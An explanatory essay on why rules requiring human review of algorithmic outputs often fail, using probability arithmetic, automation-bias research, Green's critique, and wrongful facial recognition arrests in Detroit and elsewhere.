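# Why written requirements for human review of algorithmic outputs fail in practice

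## What a review requirement is and what it assumes

Government agencies, police forces, hospitals and insurers now routinely act on the outputs of algorithms. Police may arrest someone after a system matches a face in a security video to a photograph in a database, and an agency may stop a benefit payment after a system estimates that the claim is likely to be fraudulent. Some of these systems are large machine-learning models and others are a few lines of arithmetic. All of them are sometimes wrong, and the usual legal and administrative response is to require a person to review the output before anyone acts on it.

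A review requirement is a written rule that a person must check, approve or be able to change an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect. This person, the reviewer, may be a police officer, a caseworker, a doctor or an ordinary user of the software. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as American policymakers' default safeguard now, from the White House's national AI framework to state bills.

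This arrangement is popularly called "a human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines that human as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. Human oversight is a broader term, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses for any deliberate work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It covers both a radiologist who corrects a single report and an engineer who watches for declining accuracy over thousands of cases.

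### Forms of review

Review requirements come in three main forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Decision support software gives algorithmic advice to a person who makes the decision. For example, a judge ruling on whether to release a defendant before trial weighs a risk score along with everything else. If the judge does nothing, there is no decision.

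Some review requirements call for a person to confirm an output before it takes effect. For example, a system marks a benefit claim as probably fraudulent, and a caseworker must approve the finding before payments stop. If the caseworker does nothing, payments are supposed to continue. The caseworker's screen may show the claimant's whole history, or only the fraud mark and two buttons.

Other requirements have a person reconsider the algorithm's output only after a complaint. For example, when a lender's software refuses a loan, the refusal takes effect, and a staff member reviews it only if the applicant asks. If nobody acts, the algorithm's output is final.

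*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to AI in American public benefits, similarly distinguishes a reviewer who decides whether to keep or change a finished output from an official who uses the output as one tool among others. It adds that existing research does not show which approach suits benefit agencies. The distinction is also less clear in practice, since a judge with a crowded morning list may treat the score as something to confirm, whatever the statute calls it.

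### Review as a chain

For review to correct an error, somebody has to examine the wrong output, notice that it is wrong, and then reverse it. So:

share of errors corrected = P(examined) × P(noticed, if examined) × P(reversed, if noticed)

Each probability applies only to wrong outputs. Because the three are multiplied, the share of errors corrected can't exceed the smallest of them. If reviewers notice 40% of the errors in the files they open, they will correct at most 40% of all errors, even if they open every file and have full authority to change the outputs.

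A written rule can order people to examine outputs, but it cannot order them to notice errors. That depends on whether the evidence of an error is in front of them and whether they have the time and knowledge to recognise it. Whether they then reverse the output depends on other things, such as whether the software lets them do it and how a supervisor reacts. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. If a rule requires reconsideration only after a complaint, P(examined) cannot exceed the share of wrongly treated people who complain.

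*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. It reverses the roles so that AI flags probable errors and a person corrects them, but it too gives each step its own probability, 80% in the base case. When the probability of detection fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target by reviewing AI flags alone. The number was the same when detection stayed at 80% and human correction fell to 60%, because the two probabilities are multiplied.

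In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agency's software produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers examine 90% of the outputs, notice 40% of the errors they examine and reverse 70% of the errors they notice. They therefore examine 180 of the 200 errors, notice 72 and reverse about 50. About three-quarters of the errors remain, even though reviewers examined 90% of the outputs.

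Reviewers also examine 8,820 of the 9,800 correct outputs. If they wrongly reverse 3% of these, they add about 265 errors. The agency started with 200 wrong outcomes and ends with about 415. Review would reduce the total only if reviewers wrongly reversed fewer than about one in 175 of the correct outputs they examine, which is a demanding standard for repetitive work.

The result depends heavily on the algorithm's accuracy. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewers would remove 504 errors and add 216, and review would be well worth doing. The result also depends on treating all errors alike, which is often unreasonable. Where reviewers see only outputs that would harm someone, such as proposed fraud findings, a wrongful reversal lets a person who owes money keep it. The agency in the example makes about five such mistakes for every innocent claimant it spares, and some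 people would gladly accept that ratio.

The example also shows why the override rate, the share of outputs from which reviewers depart, is so uninformative by itself. Here it is about 3%, and more than four in five of the overrides are mistakes. An auditor who saw only the 3% could not distinguish this agency from one whose reviewers were always right. At the other extreme is nominal review, which is recorded as done but could not have changed the outcome because the chance of noticing an error or of reversing it was zero. A log can show that every output was examined even when the review was nominal.

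*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. The researchers altered some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then asked 12 people with teaching experience how far they agreed with each rating. Given one planted error and one sound rating, the reviewers agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The conditions were favourable, because the reviewers had already scored every video themselves and knew that the AI could be wrong, and the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. Even so, an agreement cut-off strict enough to catch every planted error would also have rejected some sound ratings.

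### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied the noticing step since computers began to take over work in airline cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through simulated flights. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More simply, it is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

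*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the benefit and the harm of an automated aid. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had a monitoring aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid raised overall accuracy from 84% to about 89%. But on six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it responded about 65% of the time (the average number of misses in the report implies slightly less), while students with only the gauges responded 97% of the time. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it in nearly four of the six cases.

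Skitka's follow-up experiment, with 144 students, comes close to a small-scale test of a review requirement. Some students were told that they *must* verify every instruction from the aid. Half saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen. Some worked with a second crew member who shared the monitoring. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Training that taught students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.6 out of six, from 3.8 with ordinary training, but it did not reduce missed events.

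These were students with nothing at stake, doing a task they had just learned, so the exact rates probably don't generalise far. Other studies have found the same pattern to varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did.

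Expertise does not remove the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times, so they were not deferring blindly. But 38 of the switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result still does not support the assumption that an expert with AI support must do better than the expert alone.

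### Green's survey and the case for bad review

The best-known critique of review requirements uses this sort of evidence to argue against the requirements themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 40 policies from around the world that prescribe such oversight. The version published in a law journal in 2022 covers 41.

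Green sorts review requirements by what they require. Some, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict solely automated decisions, which an algorithm makes without meaningful human involvement. Others let officials use the algorithm but say they must remain free to depart from it. A more demanding group requires "meaningful" human input and usually describes the understanding and authority a reviewer needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a later law, takes a similar approach. Crootof and colleagues point out that in some of Green's examples the person oversees the process rather than ruling on individual outputs.

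Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. The evidence suggests that they defer to algorithms when they should not, and that when they do override, they often override the wrong outputs. The second flaw follows from the first, because if review does not work but everyone believes it does, the rule lends legitimacy to faulty systems. Agencies and vendors can point to the reviewer when someone asks whether the algorithm is safe, and again when it causes harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote Green's description of the result as "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms", and extend the criticism to companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" as a kind of quality mark.

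Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which holds the organisation accountable for its use of an algorithm instead of relying on individual reviewers as the main protection. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and produce empirical evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public then reviews the justification through some democratic process, and approves or rejects it before the agency may adopt the system. This reverses the burden of proof. A committee can still approve a document without proper scrutiny, just as a caseworker can approve a fraud flag. But the committee examines one system instead of 10,000 outputs, and it can demand test results that a caseworker with a single file will not see.

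Poor review may still be better than none. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that oversight is no panacea, but they say agencies need it anyway because it improves outcomes and adds context that the algorithm lacks. Their footnote for this claim cites only Green, which is odd support for it. In the invented example above, the reviewer did help 50 people out of 200 by correcting a wrong decision.

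Much of the evidence against human-machine teams also comes from a stricter test than a review requirement has to pass. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A review requirement only needs the combination to do better than the algorithm alone. In the same analysis, combinations made gains where the AI alone did not outperform people, which fits the arithmetic of the chain, since review can help most where the algorithm is bad.

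Reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, and Crootof and colleagues list several. A person can give reasons to someone who has lost a benefit, treat them with dignity, answer for the decision, or slow the process down. Crootof and colleagues object to reflexively adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without deciding which of these jobs the person is there to do. They recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, including its design, its working conditions and the organisation around it.

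All this is a fair answer to Green's point about competence, but a weaker answer to the point about legitimacy. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, a weak reviewer may well be better than none. But if the agency could adopt the algorithm only because it promised review, the proper comparison is with the older process, which made different errors. How often agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected because of the promise of review is an empirical question that a survey of policy texts cannot settle.

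### Where the blame goes

A reviewer may be held responsible for a system's errors even if they correct few of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blame for a failure falls on a person who had little control over the automated system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

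Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Something similar happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who had been glancing down before the impact. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was off whenever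 Uber's system was driving.

Elish does not dispute that the human was partly to blame in both cases, but argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators while responsibility stays with whoever is nearest to the accident. American aviation rules explicitly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

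Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technician could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard of it. A caseworker or police officer under a review requirement would find it harder to avoid blame, because the rule was written on the assumption that the reviewer could recognise errors, and the signature on the file is evidence that they looked.

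## Detroit police and three wrongful facial recognition arrests

The Detroit Police Department bought facial recognition software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a written policy. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the first policy in 2019, the local news site BridgeDetroit reported in 2026. The policy required an analyst to verify any match and a supervisor to approve the verification.

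Three people have sued after Detroit police arrested them based on a wrong facial recognition match. The ACLU of Georgia's list *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* dates Michael Oliver's arrest to July 2019, Robert Williams's to January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff's to February 2023. Woodruff's arrest is the best test of the review requirement, because the requirement had been in force for more than three years and a federal court later set out who had approved what.

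### How a search works

A search begins with a probe image, a still picture of an unknown person that police often take from a video. According to *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and other groups filed in an Ohio case, the software turns the face into a "faceprint", a coded map of the distances between its features, and compares it with faceprints made from photographs of known people, such as arrest photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns a list of candidates, usually with the highest scores at the top.

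A high score means only that a face looks more like the probe image than the faces further down the list. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the list may look the same as one that includes the right person. Detroit's examiners mainly search arrest photos, so they may be unable to find a suspect who has never been arrested.

An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and either picks one or reports no match. The pick is called an investigative lead, a possible identification that police may follow up but may not treat as proof of identity. The examiner does more than a caseworker who approves or rejects a fraud flag. The software narrows a whole database to a few dozen faces, and the examiner chooses the one police will investigate, so a wrong lead is already partly a human error.

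### Oliver, Williams and the 2019 policy

Oliver's case began when a man snatched a phone in May 2019. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a detective took a distorted still from a phone video that showed a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie but did not clearly show his face. The software returned Oliver as a possible match. Police jailed him for more than two days, although he had tattoos covering both arms and the man in the picture visibly did not. When Oliver sued, the city's lawyers argued that an eyewitness had also identified him and that this was enough to justify the arrest. The city settled in 2024 for $110,000.

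Williams spent thirty hours in custody over a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop, after a facial recognition search that used a blurry image, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Here too a person had confirmed the match, when a Shinola employee picked Williams from six photographs shown by police. But the employee had not been there during the theft and had seen the thief only in the surveillance video, so the identification added very little to the software's comparison.

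The 2019 policy came too late for Oliver. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out a search over a shop theft. It also banned the use of facial recognition on live video and at protests, required weekly reports to the board, and allowed the department to dismiss officers who broke the rules. Its central provision was that a match could be only a lead, never the sole basis for an arrest. In both earlier cases, though, someone had also identified the suspect to police.

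### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

On 29 January 2023 a man told Detroit police that someone had taken his car at gunpoint, after he had spent part of the day with a woman he had just met. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the detective on the case sent stills from the video to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit. The stills were not high-definition, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

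An examiner ran the search on 2 February and narrowed the 73 candidates it produced down to one, Woodruff. An analyst peer-reviewed the choice and the unit's executive manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the examiner got from 73 faces to one. The detective's lawyers credited FBI training in face comparison, but the exhibits they cited described neither the training nor the method. Their expert did not explain the method either.

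The next day the victim looked at a photo lineup that another detective had put together, using a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff instead of the photo the search had found. The victim picked Woodruff and said he had spent hours with the woman. The detective in charge of the case was present and asked whether he was sure, and he said yes.

She then read Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo on the upper right arm. She had not seen a tattoo in the video. On 4 February she wrote a request for an arrest warrant without mentioning the discrepancy. A police captain approved the request, a county prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.

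Police had another lead from a man they had caught driving the stolen car. He recognised the woman in the picture as a Facebook friend and called her Trinidad, the same name the victim had given. The court's account mentions no attempt to find this friend. Woodruff later argued that the detective stopped investigating once the victim picked her photo.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. The detective realised as soon as she saw her that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, which had been filmed less than three weeks earlier. Woodruff also had a large rose tattooed on her right arm.

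The detective had now noticed the error but could not easily reverse it. She called a superior, who told her to keep the questioning short and ask about an alibi. She later testified that the decision to hold Woodruff was "above" her because there was a valid warrant. By her account, she tried to call the prosecutor but could not get through. At that day's hearing, she told the magistrate that police had the wrong person, and the magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff, who had been having contractions in her cell, was released at seven that evening on a $100,000 personal bond and went to hospital. The detective said she reached the prosecutor the next morning. But at a hearing on 27 February, a different prosecutor knew nothing about a mistake, and the charges remained until 7 March.

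On 18 February, two days after telling the magistrate that Woodruff was the wrong person, the detective applied for a warrant to search her phone records. The application claimed probable cause to believe that the records would provide evidence, and it left out the pregnancy and the tattoo. A prosecutor approved it and a judge signed it, but they could not have learned from it that the detective believed Woodruff was innocent. The detective later testified that she had wanted the records to "clear her even more", and that police never carried out the search.

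### Why successive sign-offs are not independent

The police appear to have followed the main requirements of the 2019 policy. An analyst checked the match, a manager approved it, and the match was not the sole basis for the arrest because the victim had also picked Woodruff. Six people, including the victim, could have stopped the false lead between the examiner's choice and the arrest warrant.

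If the six reviewers had worked independently, they could have caught most wrong leads, even if each caught only 40%. The first would let 60% through, and the second would let through 60% of those, leaving 36%. After all six, about 5% would remain.

But if the second reviewer always follows the first, the two together catch only 40%, and adding four more who do the same does not raise that figure. A second reviewer who takes a fresh look at one file in four, and otherwise follows the first, raises the total only from 40% to 46%.

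Reviewers can also miss the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose that half of all wrong leads have a flaw visible in the file, which each reviewer notices 80% of the time, and that the other half have no visible flaw. Each reviewer then catches 40% of all wrong leads. Two reviewers working separately catch 48% between them, and even a hundred could not catch more than 50%, because none of them can see the evidence that would expose the rest.

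These numbers are invented, but both problems appear in Woodruff's case. The analyst and the manager reviewed a choice that the examiner had already made, so they probably asked whether Woodruff looked like the woman in the video, rather than the harder question of which of the 73 candidates, if any, was that woman. The department could have given the analyst all 73 faces without revealing the examiner's choice, and then compared the two answers. The captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate approved a written request that reported a victim's firm identification. The request omitted Woodruff's tattoo, which the detective knew about, and her pregnancy, which the detective did not yet know about.

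The victim's identification of Woodruff was not independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not derive from the algorithm's output or from someone influenced by it. Although the victim, unlike the examiner, had met the suspect, Woodruff was in the lineup only because the software had found her face similar to the suspect's. ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) argues that the other photos in such a lineup will necessarily look less like the suspect, so a witness can easily pick the innocent look-alike. Detroit's police chief conceded in 2023 that it was possible to "taint the photo lineup" in this way.

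Another invented example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect who is there for an unrelated reason 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is there because software selected a look-alike, witnesses might pick that person 40% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, although the witness may be just as confident.

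### The 2025 ruling

Woodruff's lawsuit became public in August 2023. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reported that police leaders defended the software and blamed the photo lineup and a detective. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but only imperfectly, because the detective had a warning in the criminal record and did not pass it on.

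Judge Judith Levy nevertheless ruled for the detective in August 2025, without a trial, largely because of the warrant. Under the applicable law, a warrant that looks valid and has a magistrate's approval is generally a complete defence against a false arrest claim. To overcome that defence, Woodruff had to show that the detective had knowingly or recklessly made false statements or omissions, and that they were material to probable cause, the reasonable grounds required for an arrest.

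Woodruff argued that the warrant request left out three facts. The first was that the lineup photo was eight years old, but another detective had chosen the photo and there was no sign that the defendant knew its age. The second was the tattoo. Levy wrote that leaving it out may have been negligent but held that the omission was not material, since a tattoo might be small, faded or out of the camera's view. The third was the pregnancy, which the defendant did not know about when she wrote the request. Woodruff also argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. This did not help her case legally, because a court judges a warrant's validity by what the application contains, not by what the police could have found out.

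So the magistrate's signature did not prevent the wrongful arrest, and it later helped protect the detective from liability for it. Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff's arguments could not succeed under current law. The city had already left the case by agreement in November 2024.

Levy did not decide whether a facial recognition lead and a lineup built on it can together justify an arrest. The ACLU had argued that they cannot, but Woodruff's lawyer expressly declined to adopt the argument, and courts normally decide only the arguments that the parties make. Levy still took the ACLU's points seriously, including evidence that human review may fail to correct the software's errors and may even make them worse. She added in a footnote that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, which protects officials from paying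 damages unless existing law made it clear that their conduct was unlawful.

In November 2026, a Kentucky judge let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed and denied the detective qualified immunity at that stage (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The arrest allegedly rested on a match alone, while Detroit's detective also had a victim's identification, so the different outcomes on immunity are compatible. Together, the two rulings could give police an incentive to add a lineup to every match.

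Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that an appeal was planned, and Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* described it as under way. The outcome is unclear. The ACLU cited the ruling in its April 2026 Ohio brief but listed no decision by a higher court, which suggests there had been none by then.

### The 2024 settlement

Detroit had begun tightening its rules in August 2023, before Levy ruled. In June 2024 it settled Williams's lawsuit on terms that covered policy as well as money. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years, during which the department may not propose weakening the protections it added.

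Two of the new rules address the problem in Woodruff's case. Police may not hold a photo lineup based on a facial recognition lead alone. A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. To arrest someone or request an arrest warrant, police need "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond the lead and a lineup identification, such as DNA or phone location data.

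The rules for photo lineups have also changed. The officer who presents the photos must not know which one shows the suspect, and must show them one at a time. The photos must date from around the time of the crime and may not come from a facial recognition search. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, a requirement that would have excluded the Shinola employee in Williams's case.

An examiner's report must now include the original probe image, any edited version, and a list of anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also state how many other photos of the lead are in the database and when each was taken. If the database holds five photos of a person and the search returned only one of them, an investigator has a reason to doubt the match. Police must attach the report to any warrant request for the person it names, so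 a prosecutor would now learn that a hat hid half the suspect's face.

The settlement also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to sign each lead, and two commanding officers to approve any arrest or warrant request that follows. These approvals alone might achieve little, for the reasons the arithmetic shows. The evidence rules matter more because they give later reviewers something to examine that did not come from the software.

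Woodruff's arrest would have broken several of these rules. As far as the court record shows, police had only the search to connect her with the crime before the lineup, so the rules would have barred the lineup. The mug shot was also too old, and the detective in charge should not have been in the room. Even after the victim picked her, police would have needed more evidence to arrest her.

Much still depends on what a supervisor counts as independent evidence. The directive gives "eyewitness testimony" as an example of acceptable further evidence, and the form that commanders sign has a box for "Witness Statements" alongside boxes for DNA and fingerprint matches. Under the directive, a lineup pick is clearly not enough, but a hurried commander could tick the witness box for one. On paper, any violation of the policy is major misconduct, with dismissal as the penalty.

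### What the search counts show

Detroit police now use facial recognition far less. BridgeDetroit reports 115 search requests in 2020, 28 searches in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The department describes the 2025 figure as a 91% fall from 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. Both the department and an ACLU lawyer attribute the decline to the stricter rules.

They are probably right, at least in part. The steep fall came after the department began to change its procedures in August 2023 and continued after the settlement. The department has spent nothing on facial recognition vendors since 2022, which poorly explains a fall that began in 2024. Lawsuits and bad publicity might have discouraged detectives regardless of the rules, and changes in violent crime could have affected the number of requests. Searches might also have moved to the Michigan State Police, who run them for local forces,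 though Detroit's department says its reports include these. BridgeDetroit tried to check with the state police, who quoted $1,000 for the records, and it was still waiting for an answer to a narrower request when it published.

Even if the rules caused the whole fall in searches, the counts are weak evidence of how well examiners reviewed the results. In 2020 about 60% of requests led to a possible match, so examiners did not pick a lead every time, but this rate, like any override rate, does not show whether they rejected the right candidates. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Examiners may have become stricter, or the images may have been worse, and nine cases are too few to tell. Fewer searches should still mean fewer wrongful arrests, because fewer people come under suspicion through the software. Some violent crimes may also go unsolved as a result, but the counts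 do not measure that.

Any remaining errors would fall mainly on Black residents. Levy's opinion notes evidence that facial recognition produces more false matches for people of colour, women and young people. All but four of the people Detroit police tried to identify with it in 2020 were Black, as were all nine in 2025.

The department says it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement required an audit of every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant, and the department had to notify the prosecutor where they found none. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings, so the number of people Detroit police arrested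 on only a lead and a lineup remains unknown.

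## Facial recognition arrests elsewhere and experiments on the human face check

Many American police departments have a rule like Detroit's that a facial recognition match is only a lead. The best evidence of how often police follow this rule comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters used contracts, news stories and records requests to identify 75 departments that use the software. Forty shared records of cases in which the software had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

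Fifteen of the 23 departments is 65%, but this doesn't measure the share of arrests, since a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that makes them every month. Nobody knows whether the other 52 departments made such arrests. Departments that keep detailed records and give them to reporters are probably more careful than most, so 65% is probably an underestimate. It is also a rough figure, because 23 departments is a small sample. One vendor alone, Clearview AI, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools. Still, the 15 departments were spread over 12 states, so Detroit was hardly an outlier.

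### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. The detective could not identify them from surveillance videos, and Feldman, who had a brain injury, remembered almost nothing. Months later the detective ran a still from a blurry video through a program that searches more than 250,000 mug shots. The program's manual specifies high-quality images, but a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the face in the still. The program returned several names, and the detective pursued one of them, Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent connection to the scene.

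Under the city's policy, search results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. In August 2021 police showed Feldman six photographs. According to the Post, body-camera footage shows that he put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this choice, and when Feldman wavered, one of them asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and hair, and then to picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo.

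The lineup briefly worked as a check, because the witness rejected the lead, but the detective talked him out of it. Once Feldman had signed, the facial recognition search was no longer the sole basis for the arrest, so police could say, as in Woodruff's case, that they had complied with the wording of the policy.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His public defender, Brooke Lima, had never heard of police using facial recognition until she read his police report. The video came to light only when an officer mentioned it in a deposition. In February 2024 a judge watched it and immediately excluded the identification, finding that the detectives had pushed Feldman for a statement and suggested which photo showed their suspect. Lima asked the lead detective at the hearing whether this was a reliable way to identify someone,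 and he said he did not believe so. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

Gatlin got an effective review two and a half years after the lineup, from people the policy did not rely on. Lima had a reason to doubt the match and the time to investigate it, the video was evidence independent of the software, and the judge had the power to throw out the identification.

### Williams, Lipps, Dillon and Choudhury

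Four more cases became widely known in 2026. Few people seem to dispute that police had the wrong person in each, since the charges were dropped or officers released the person. But most of what follows about the detectives' conduct comes from the arrested people and their lawyers, and no court has ruled on it.

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when guards at a military base found a Maryland warrant for her in June 2021. Someone had been withdrawing cash from other people's bank accounts, and according to an ACLU (2026) letter to police in Prince George's County, a bank investigator had circulated a picture of the thief on an email list for police and private investigators. An unknown member of the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator mentioned the software to police in one county but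 wrote to police in two others only that the bank had "recognized" Williams from the earlier case.

A detective in the first county emailed colleagues that it was unclear how the bank had identified Williams and that they would need to verify the identification separately. The detective who took over the Prince George's case apparently never asked how she had been identified. He compared her prison photos with the bank's pictures and wrote that they matched, and Williams spent six months in jail.

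Prince George's County police had no facial recognition policy at the time. Their current policy bars using a result as the sole basis for probable cause, but according to the ACLU it does not cover searches run by outsiders. A detective who doesn't know that a lead came from software has no reason to apply the rule, so the same thing could happen again.

Angela Lipps's case also began with bank fraud and an out-of-state warrant. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she had never been there. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles away. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

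In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she did not fit the suspect's description, and that he did not disclose that the search had used the photo on the suspect's fake ID instead of the surveillance footage. The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. She also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the match too weak to support charges, and that Fargo had no policy, training or oversight for facial recognition. If Fargo had no policy, her case is not an example of a written rule failing, although the outcome was much the same as in St. Louis, which had a written rule.

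In Robert Dillon's case, police allegedly had independent evidence that pointed away from him. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) dates the facial recognition match to 2023 and the arrest to eight months later. Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, told police he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). He was later cleared.

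According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), police had searched a database of licence plate readings, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the date of the crime. The complaint alleges that the warrant application omitted this, the poor quality of the probe image, and Dillon's physical differences from the suspect. Dillon wants the court to order three agencies to adopt policies and training. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* lists safeguards he says the agencies lacked, including image quality checks and supervisor approval, but neither of these would have brought the licence plate data to a magistrate's attention.

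In England, national police guidance also treats matches as investigative leads only. Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury arrested for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photo police matched was over four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury spent nearly ten hours in custody, until the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the picture. They could get the mistake reversed the same day, unlike the detective who realised that Porcha Woodruff was the wrong woman.

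### Osorio v. Kilmer

Police in Florence, Kentucky, one of the cities in the Post's survey, had arrested people without corroborating the match in four cases. One had ended in a guilty plea and three were still pending. In 2024 Florence police also arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque (it is unclear whether his was one of the four cases). *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the software had returned two different men for the same image. The detective did not need to be skilled at comparing faces to see that at least one match had to be wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

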